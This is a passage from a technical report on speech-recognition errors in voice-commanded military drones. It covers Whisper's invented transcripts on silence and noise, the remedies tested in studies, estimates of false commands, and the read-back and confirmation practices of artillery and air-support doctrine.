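A detector is most likely to delete faint and unusual voices, as the earlier results on whispering showed. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (2024) reports that a detector also wrongly marked recordings of people with speech disorders as containing no speech, more often than noise alone would explain. A detector might also miss speech from an exhausted or injured soldier. One-word orders are at risk too, because detection software often ignores very short bursts of sound,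 and a shouted "stop" may last less than half a second.

On a push-to-talk radio, the key can replace the detector. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) describes a system that uses a detector only when no signal from the key is available. The key won't cut out a faint voice, but if it sticks, all the audio reaches the recogniser.

### Thresholds on the recogniser's own scores

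Developers can make Whisper's standard no-speech filter stricter by lowering its threshold, but the benefit depends on the model. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered the threshold for large-v3 from 0.6 to 0.5, the average share of non-speech clips that produced text fell only from 47.2% to 46.0%. For the medium model, a threshold of 0.4 cut that share from 29.5% to 13.1%, but the filter also rejected 0.8% of audiobook recordings, up from 0.1%.

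These scores probably work worst on a faint one-word order. Confidence in the text is averaged over its tokens, and a single word has only one or two. If static covers part of "abort", the no-speech probability may be high and the confidence low, just as for static alone.

Further training can also make the scores useless. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), researchers trained Whisper on clips that typically began with only 0.04 seconds of silence. Its no-speech probability on silent audio fell from over 90% to 8.8%, so a threshold of 0.6 would no longer catch anything. The test recordings began with 1.9 seconds of silence on average, and the model invented phrases during it. Trimming that silence removed seven of eight such inventions. Training the model to imitate the original Whisper's output as well as the transcripts prevented all of them on 5,750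 recordings. An army that adapts a recogniser to its own accents should recheck the no-speech score afterwards.

Repetition checks are less likely to delete an order, because a command that a soldier says two or three times is too short to look like a loop. Software that removes repeats instead of rejecting the text is riskier, because it could shorten "heading three three three" to "heading three".

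Combining methods seems to work better than any threshold alone. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that is also the voice interface for Unitree robots. A detector and two confidence thresholds reduced the rate of invented transcripts on empty audio to below 2%, with no measurable loss of real speech. This still misses the company's target of zero on 1,500 clips of silence and noise.

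### Lists of known inventions

Recognisers repeatedly invent the same phrases, so software can find and delete them in each transcript. Barański and colleagues built a list of such phrases from Whisper's output on non-speech audio. They left out phrases common in ordinary English, including "thank you", "so" and "okay", because people really say them. The list therefore omits the most frequent invention, "thank you", but includes the second most frequent, "thanks for watching".

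On the recordings with added sounds, deleting loops and listed phrases cut the word error rate from 105% to 17%. Adding Silero cut it to 6.5%, slightly better than Silero alone. But a list works badly on sounds that produce phrases not on it. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied a short list to street noise, the share of clips that produced text fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

An army could block "thank you" without much risk, since it isn't used as a vehicle command. "Okay" and "go ahead" are harder to block because they might confirm an order. The short list also contains "I'm going to go to the right", which Whisper repeatedly produced from environmental sounds. A vehicle might turn in response to the invented phrase, but blocking it would also remove a real report from a driver.

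A list of known inventions is safer to use when another check has already established that nobody is speaking. Zolkepli compared Whisper's output with a list of 40,891 inventions. When a detector found no speech in a clip, 54% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry. Roughly a fifth of outputs also matched on clips with speech from the same collection, and some of those were probably words people actually said.

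### Changing the recogniser's internal activity

Steering alters a model's internal values while it runs, without retraining it. In June 2026, Aparin and colleagues applied it to Whisper's encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the encoder's vectors as a long list of features, only 50 of which are active at a time. A classifier then identified the features that best predicted whether a non-speech clip would get past Whisper's filter. For large-v3, the researchers chose ten of the 10,240 features. During transcription, the software shifts those ten away from the values associated with invented text and converts the list back into a vector.

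Steering cut the share of non-speech clips that got past the filter from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3, and from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small model. The small model's word error rate on clear audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.5%. Large-v3's rate nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.7%, and its rate on harder audiobooks rose from 4.0% to 7.6%, so the researchers' description of the loss on speech as small is only partly true. For large-v3, a milder setting that steers one layer of the encoder instead of two looks like the better choice. It let 29.03% of non-speech clips through, with word error rates of 2.4% on clear audiobooks and 4.9% on harder ones.

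Steering raised errors far more on Chinese speech. Large-v3's character error rate on one test set rose from 9% to 60%, or to 43% with the milder setting. Aparin and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. Accented English over a radio may also differ from the autoencoder's training data, so an army would have to test steering on its own recordings.

The projection method that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published in September 2026 works on the decoder instead. They compared the decoder's internal values for non-speech clips on which Whisper invented text with those for clips it correctly left empty, and found the directions in which the two groups differed most. For a single direction b of length 1, the software replaces the decoder's vector h with

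h′ = h − α(h · b)b

At α = 1, this removes the component of h along b. The change mainly raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's ordinary filter rejects more clips. The always-on version applies the change to every recording. The gated version first runs Whisper normally, then applies the change in a second pass only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%.

The same study compared several remedies on large-v3. The rates for non-speech clips are averages over three collections. Each pair of audiobook figures gives the clear recordings first and the harder ones second.

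| Remedy | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate on audiobooks | Audiobook recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's standard filter | 47.2% | 4.1% / 5.9% | 0.04% / 0% |
| Voice activity detector | 5.2% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.2% / 6.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Always-on projection | 0.9% | 13.0% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 11.5% |

On these figures, the detector is the best choice for most purposes. Gated projection left text on slightly fewer clips, but it rejected real speech that the detector let through. But audiobooks are easy for a detector, and its advantage could shrink on faint voices. Gated projection may also have trouble with faint voices, since unclear speech is more likely to reach the 5% gate. With the medium model, it rejected 4% of the clear audiobook recordings and 10% of the harder ones.

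Projection also seems to suppress invented transcripts more strongly than steering does. On the same collection of street noise, gated projection reduced large-v3's rate of invented transcripts from 76% to 3%, while steering reduced it from 96% to 20%. The comparison is approximate because the starting rates differ, as the two teams counted inventions differently.

### Retraining

Training a recogniser on noise paired with empty transcripts can teach it to stay silent on noise, but it may learn to stay silent on speech too. Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio, after which it produced text for only 0.01% of street-noise clips. However, its word error rate on audiobooks was 100%, presumably because it no longer wrote anything. Retraining only the three attention heads most responsible for invented text worked much better. The share of noise clips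 that produced text fell from 99.97% to 15.5%, and the word error rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A milder version of the same problem appears in Zolkepli's September 2026 benchmark. The developers of one model, a Malay adaptation of Whisper turbo, had added noise paired with empty transcripts to its training data. The adapted model wrote words for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 59.5% for turbo. But it wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech, and soldiers often repeat urgent orders. It also recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for turbo. The phrases were in 83 languages, so specialising in Malay probably caused part of that loss.

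To separate the two effects, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in each pair used some real speech, plus silence, noise and music with empty transcripts. One run also used 22,845 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, with correct transcripts. In that run, the model learned both to ignore noise that might make it invent "thank you for watching" and to write the phrase when somebody says it. Adding the spoken phrases reduced inventions on real recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and helped the model recover more spoken phrases in 32.

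| Version of large-v3 | Voice-free recordings with words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Quietest run without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| Same settings with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% |
| Zolkepli's preferred run | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The preferred run also reduced inventions on silence from 61.9% to 2.4%, but the lower figure represents only one clip out of 42. If the clips were a random sample, the true rate could be from under 0.1% to about 13%. Most of the voice-free recordings were in the test because large-v3 had already written words on them, so the rate on ordinary noise should be lower than 47.8%. For tasking, the run with 24.1% may be the better compromise, since it halves the inventions with a small loss of accuracy.

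Of these tests, the phrase test is the most like short military orders, because its phrases typically have two words. But the voices were synthetic, and the training recordings came from the same synthesisers, so the method may help less with real voices. An army could record its soldiers saying "okay", "go ahead" and the commands, and train the recogniser on these recordings together with idle noise from its vehicles.

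The method could also backfire. Petrocheilos and colleagues found that adding short utterances and clips with empty transcripts made one of their models produce more stock phrases. The counts were small (24 phrases with this material and 20 without), and the researchers later attributed the problem to how they had prepared another part of the training data.

Preventing invented words next to real speech needs a different kind of training. In *Grounded in Sound*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a recogniser built on a language model write eight transcripts of each recording, and rewarded those that both matched the correct text and fitted the sound, as scored by a second, fixed recogniser. Compared with rewarding correct text alone, this cut inserted words in recordings of meetings by 28% with close microphones and 22% with a distant one. With the distant microphone, the recogniser inserted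 1,004 fewer words but left out 320 more. In a military order, this training would do more harm than good if it made the recogniser leave out a "not".

### False commands on an idle channel

What matters for tasking is how often an invention becomes a command. For a channel on which nobody is speaking, a rough estimate is

false commands per hour = n × h × c

where n is the number of segments an hour that reach the recogniser, h is the share that produce text, and c is the share of that text that the language model reads as a valid command. An open microphone cut into six-second segments gives n = 600. With h at 2.4%, from Zolkepli's silent clips, and c at an assumed 0.5%, the result is

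600 × 0.024 × 0.005 ≈ 0.07

or about one false command every 14 hours. Fifty such channels would produce 3.6 an hour. The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions:

| Assumption changed | n | h | c | False commands per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| Upper end of the range for 42 clips | 600 | 13% | 0.5% | 0.39 |
| Rate from the difficult voice-free recordings | 600 | 47.8% | 0.5% | 1.4 |
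| Recogniser that tends to invent radio phrases | 600 | 2.4% | 5% | 0.72 |
| Push-to-talk with ten accidental key presses an hour | 10 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.001 |

Nobody appears to have published a value for c, and it could easily be ten times higher or lower than assumed here. The value of c depends on the language model as well as the recogniser, because phonetic repair can turn harmless text into a command. Push-to-talk makes the largest difference in the table and needs no change to the recogniser. A detector that blocked 90% of idle segments would reduce the rate tenfold if the sounds it let through were no more likely to produce text than those it blocked.

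### Weighing lost orders against invented ones

The projection results show why a single score cannot determine which system is safer. Suppose an operator gives 20 orders an hour on the same open channel, and the rates from the clear audiobooks apply. Gated projection would lose about 0.6 orders an hour and produce 0.12 false commands, while always-on projection would lose 2.1 orders and produce 0.03 false commands. Switching to always-on therefore loses about 16 more orders for each false command it prevents. If c were 5% instead of 0.5%, it would lose fewer than two.

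Whether either drawback is acceptable depends on the orders. When a drone ignores "zoom in", the operator can say it again. If it misses "abort", there may be no time to repeat the order, while an invented "abort" could land it among the enemy. The harm also changes during a mission, since a false order to move is less dangerous when a vehicle is parked with its engine off than when it is beside a column of infantry.

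Speech-detection competitions balance missed speech against false alarms by giving each a weight. The *Fearless Steps Challenge Phase-1 Evaluation Plan* (2022) combines the two into one error score and measures missed speech as a share of all speaking time, so a lost "stop" lasting 0.4 seconds in ten minutes of speech counts as a miss of under 0.07%. An army would do better to count lost orders separately for each command, and to include faint and shouted recordings of the urgent ones.

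Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful segments and marking them for another transcription or a human check, so software does not have to either carry them out or delete them. On a live channel, the system could tell the operator that it may have missed something, but if the channel is noisy, operators might get so many alerts that they ignore them.

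## Read-back, confirmation and refusal

Armed forces used read-back to catch misheard orders long before speech recognisers existed. The receiver repeats the important parts, and the sender listens for mistakes before anyone acts. A machine can also read an order back, ask a question or refuse the order. All of this takes time, and saving time is a major reason for using voice.

### Read-back in artillery and close air support

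An observer who wants artillery fire sends a request to a fire direction centre, which works out how to aim the guns. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a student handout, divides the request into three transmissions, and the centre reads back each one. An observer who notices an error says "correction" and repeats the whole transmission. The centre then announces which unit will fire, how many rounds, and any changes to the request, and the observer reads that back. The two sides therefore check both what the centre heard and what it will do. If the observer adds "at my command", the gun crews wait until the observer says "fire".

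In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, and the crew has to repeat only part of the controller's nine-line briefing. The American joint manual *JP 3-09.3*, in the edition that replaced the July 2009 one, requires the crew to repeat the target's elevation (line 4), its location (line 6) and any restrictions, such as the direction of attack. A wrong elevation or location can send a bomb to the wrong place, and many restrictions keep aircraft and weapons away from friendly forces. NATO procedure also requires the crew to repeat line 8, the position of the nearest friendly troops.

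If the crew will bomb coordinates without having to see the target, it must read back the elevation and location from the aircraft's system or from the weapon. The controller then hears the numbers that will guide the bomb, so the read-back also exposes typing mistakes. The crew must not change the coordinates after the read-back.

Artillery doctrine also requires speed. *FM 6-30*, an American manual for artillery observers, tells the whole team to keep reducing the time a fire mission takes. But *JP 3-09.3* warns controllers that reading a briefing too quickly causes confusion and delays the attack when they have to repeat it.

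### How often people miss a wrong read-back

The best evidence on how well read-back works comes from air traffic control. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American approach-control facilities. About 1% of the pilots' read-backs contained an error, and controllers missed or did not correct 40% of those errors, leaving about four uncorrected errors per 1,000 read-backs. Errors were more common when the controller put more information into one message. Pilots fully read back only 60% of messages, and some replied with just "roger", which gives the controller nothing to check.

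A later study of the same kind of traffic had much worse results, according to *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017). Pilots got 6% of read-backs wrong and 92% of those errors went uncorrected, which is about 55 uncorrected errors per 1,000 read-backs. The difference may come from how the researchers counted errors. Chen and colleagues give an example from Kennedy airport in New York, where a controller said "taxi right alfa" and the pilot's reply left out the turn. The controller let it pass, perhaps because only a right turn led to the destination. A strict count would treat this as an uncorrected error.

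Very few of these errors have serious consequences. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 uncorrected errors. However, a pilot who misspeaks in a read-back may still do the right thing, whereas a drone will carry out exactly the finished task it reads back. A missed error would therefore lead to a wrong action far more often with a drone.

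### What a machine should read back

If an operator says "Drone two, hold at fifty" and the drone is about to hold at 15 metres, the reply determines whether the operator can notice the mistake.

| Machine's reply | The recogniser wrote "fifteen" | The transcript was right, but the language model set 15 metres |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" | Error stays hidden | Error stays hidden |
| The transcript | Operator can hear the error | Error stays hidden |
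| The planned action | Operator can hear the error | Operator can hear the error |

The planned action is therefore the most useful thing to repeat, as long as the software takes it from the finished task, just as a pilot reads coordinates from the weapon. If a language model composes the read-back separately, it could announce 50 metres while the task still contains 15. A fixed template filled in from the task avoids this. The software should also lock the task once the operator approves it, and ask for approval again if anything changes.

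The machine should read numbers back digit by digit because the operator can mishear it. "One five" and "five zero" are easier to tell apart over a noisy radio than "fifteen" and "fifty", and *JP 3-09.3* has controllers give headings this way. The read-back should also say when there are no restrictions. If the recogniser drops "do not cross the river", hearing "no restrictions" will alert the operator, whereas a read-back that skips empty fields will sound complete. Similarly, before the collision near Washington, the crew's reply did not repeat the blocked words.

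A read-back of ten words takes about four seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, so it roughly doubles the time it takes to give a short order. But one read-back can cover a group. When crews have to find the target by eye or sensor before they attack, *JP 3-09.3* requires a reply only from the lead aircraft, unless the controller asks for more.

### When the machine should ask

A machine that asks about every order will be slow. A simple rule is to ask only when

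p × C > A

where p is the chance that the task is wrong, C is the cost of carrying out a wrong task, and A is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that "hold at 15 metres" is wrong. Sorting out a wrong height would take 200 seconds, and asking takes 5. Acting at once costs an average of 0.05 × 200 = 10 seconds, so the machine should ask. The table changes the order and the circumstances. All the numbers are invented.

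| Order | p | C | A | p × C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at 15 metres | 5% | 200 s | 5 s | 10 s | Ask |
| Zoom in | 5% | 10 s | 5 s | 0.5 s | Act |
| Hold at 15 metres, under fire | 5% | 200 s | 30 s | 10 s | Act |
| Cross the river, under fire | 5% | 3,600 s | 30 s | 180 s | Ask |

Asking is more dangerous under fire because it causes delay. But noise and shouting also raise p, so the machine may still have to ask. Some harms, such as a death, can't be expressed in seconds. An army would probably require confirmation of certain orders regardless of the calculation, as the Mälardalen swarm software does for critical commands.

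The rule also assumes that the operator notices every error when asked. If the operator notices only a share d of them, asking is worthwhile when

p × d × C > A

If errors are corrected 60% of the time, as they were by controllers in the study by Cardosi and colleagues, the first example gives 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 seconds, and the machine should still ask. The result drops to 0.8 seconds with the 8% from the later study, so asking isn't worth the time. The system would then need a better check, because the order is still just as likely to be wrong.

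### Why a confidence score may not be a probability

The machine has to estimate p, usually from a confidence score. A score of 0.95 is a true probability, or "calibrated", only if 95% of the orders with that score are right. If the machine gives "hold at 15 metres" a score of 0.99 when such orders are wrong 5% of the time, it will calculate an expected loss of 2 seconds and act without asking.

Whisper's scores are not reliably calibrated. It can assign high confidence to text it invented, and the Swiss German training left its no-speech probability far too low on silent audio.

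A language model's stated confidence has an even weaker basis. The model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and in a cascade it never receives the audio. The swarm software's rule for lowering the confidence after a repair is not based on measured error rates either. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes drone software that rejects orders with low confidence, but it does not give the threshold or test whether the scores match the actual error rates.

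Developers can test calibration by grouping recorded orders by score and counting how many in each group were recognized correctly. Testing high scores takes many recordings. With a true error rate of 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 300 orders (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test would also have to cover noisy vehicles and different accents, since scores that are accurate in a quiet room may be too high elsewhere.

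### Restricted commands and refusal

For *In-Vehicle Speech Recognition for Voice-Driven UAV Control*, Park and Geng (2023) consulted military aviation officials and defined about 300 commands that a pilot could use to direct several drones. The pilot calls a drone by name and then gives a command of up to about five words. If the recogniser's first choice of words is not a valid command, the software tries the second and third. For example, it changes "report route altitude" to "report loiter altitude". The recogniser alone got 1.8% of commands wrong, and this correction removed about 65% of those errors. The 50 speakers recorded the commands in a clean environment, so the error rate in an aircraft would probably be higher.

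The small vocabulary also made the system fast. A simple recogniser needed less than a tenth of a second per command on a modest laptop, while a neural network on the same machine needed 2 to 9 seconds and was hardly more accurate. But operators would have to learn the commands, which developers of systems that accept free phrasing want to avoid.

Park and Geng's software also refuses commands that do not fit the drone's current mission. If it recognises "ready for launch" during a surveillance flight, it notifies the pilot that the command is not allowed. In a simulation it accepted all 100 suitable commands and refused all 100 unsuitable ones. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not how many misheard orders the rules would catch. They would not catch a wrong waypoint number, for example, because it fits the mission as well as the right one. The drone also cannot start a new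 mission until the current one has ended or failed, so the software might refuse a genuine change of plan.

Nelson and colleagues treat every order as a request that the drone may shorten or refuse. Their software checks the planned path against the terrain and other drones. In their example settings, one "go left" moves the drone by at most a metre, so mistaking "left" for "right" would do little harm, but flying 50 metres would take at least 50 orders. The software also discards speech that matches nothing on its list of commands. If the operator gets no reply, they can't easily tell whether an order was discarded or delayed. The team has tested the voice commands only in a laboratory with a simulated drone.

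### Closing words and stop words

Some systems act only on orders that end with an agreed word. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built a robot arm that waits for "execute". This saved time, because an earlier version had waited for three seconds of silence. A closing word would also stop most conversation and invented text from becoming orders. On a push-to-talk radio, it would block an order that was cut off because the operator released the key early. It would not help if the operator pressed the key late and lost the start of the order, because "cross the river, hold at fifty, execute" still sounds complete.

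Three people tested the robot arm with 30 commands. The average word accuracy was 97.9%, and the recogniser detected the closing word, "execute", every time. But one word was missing or wrong in 10 of the 87 recordings in the results table, so detecting "execute" is weak evidence that the rest of the order is correct. The table also omits one of the 30 commands, and the third speaker's average matches the listed scores only if the recogniser got none of that command right.

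The arm also halts when someone says "stop", a command that bypasses the language model. The halt took 1.41 seconds on average. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 21 metres in that time. A physical button could avoid the speech recognition delay if the operator has a free hand.

Asking the user to confirm a stop word would defeat its purpose, so the word should trigger something fairly harmless, such as hovering. The arm resumes when the user says "okay", which is a poor choice because all seven recognisers in the study of conference calls invented that word. A distinctive phrase would be safer and take hardly any longer to say.

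Pilots use repetition to make a stop call more reliable. The standard call in *JP 3-09.3* is "abort, abort, abort", unless the radio is insecure and the controller and crew have agreed on a code. If a recogniser missed each "abort" 5% of the time, independently, and the software acted when it detected at least two of the three, it would miss only 0.7% of calls, and a single invented "abort" would not trigger it. A burst of noise that covered the whole call would still make the software miss it.

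### Maps and screens

A map can show at a glance that a drone is about to fly to the wrong side of a river. It is less useful for catching a wrong height, which has to be shown as a number beside the route. Reading a display usually takes less time than listening to a sentence, but the operator has to look away from the surroundings, so a display suits a vehicle crew with screens better than a soldier on foot.

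Air controllers already use displays in this way. According to *JP 3-09.3*, a controller's screen can show the aircraft's position and the point it has designated as the target, updated every five seconds. The manual advises turning the updates off after the check so that they do not interfere with voice traffic.

A display also makes it easier to correct a plan. Sangchai and colleagues show the user the robot arm's plan before the arm moves, and in a demonstration the user reversed the order of the actions by saying "Swap the action order". For a drone, the display could highlight any word that the language model had repaired, so that the operator can check it. Retired controllers gave Chen and colleagues similar advice about software that compares instructions with pilots' read-backs. They wanted it to show the differences, and to delay its alert in case the controller was already correcting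 the error.

### Approving without checking

Confirmation takes only a few seconds and may expose a misheard word, a misread transcript or an order that nobody gave, but only if the operator checks the read-back carefully. If 2% of read-backs are wrong, the operator will approve about fifty correct ones for every wrong one, and saying "yes" may become a habit. An operator under fire also has a strong reason to approve quickly.

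No published study appears to have measured how often soldiers approve a wrong drone task. The controllers who left 40% or more of read-back errors uncorrected are the closest comparison, but they were checking people instead of machines. An army could measure this by planting errors in read-backs during exercises, as one Utah sheriff's office did with draft reports.

The machine could also ask the operator for the height instead of a "yes". The operator would say "five zero", and the software would compare the answer with the task, so an invented "okay" could not approve anything. This would take a second or two longer and would probably make operators check more carefully, although someone who had just heard "one five" might repeat it without thinking. Comparing whole sentences would be harder. Chen and colleagues found that correct read-backs often change the word order or leave out details,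 so software that required identical wording would raise frequent false alarms.

An order that nobody spoke is especially hard to catch when several people share a system. Suppose a recogniser turns static into "drone two, move to the bridge", and the read-back reaches a gunner who assumes the commander gave the order and so has no reason to object. Air traffic recordings suggest that people are not good at checking who is speaking. Cardosi and colleagues found 79 cases in which a pilot replied with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53% of these discrepancies were never corrected. The read-back should therefore name the microphone the order came from and go to the person who uses it. This requires a separate channel for each crew member.

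### What is public about military systems

Little is public about how military voice systems confirm orders. The Russian system requires the operator to approve the start of a task. Public sources do not appear to describe which orders need confirmation in Anura, Avalon or the software in the Pentagon's contest, or what the machine reads back.

Roque and colleagues describe a component of the American artillery training software that decides whether a request needs a spoken confirmation and produces it with a synthetic voice. When the software has trouble, it tries to alert the instructor, but a soldier in combat may have nobody to take over.

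Doctrine for aircraft already allows part of the exchange without speech. An earlier edition of *JP 3-09.3* accepted a "verbal or digital read-back" of the mandatory items. The later edition still requires controllers to authorize an attack or call it off by voice first, though they may send the same instruction digitally immediately afterwards. These rules assume that the voice message goes to a pilot, who can notice that an instruction makes no sense.
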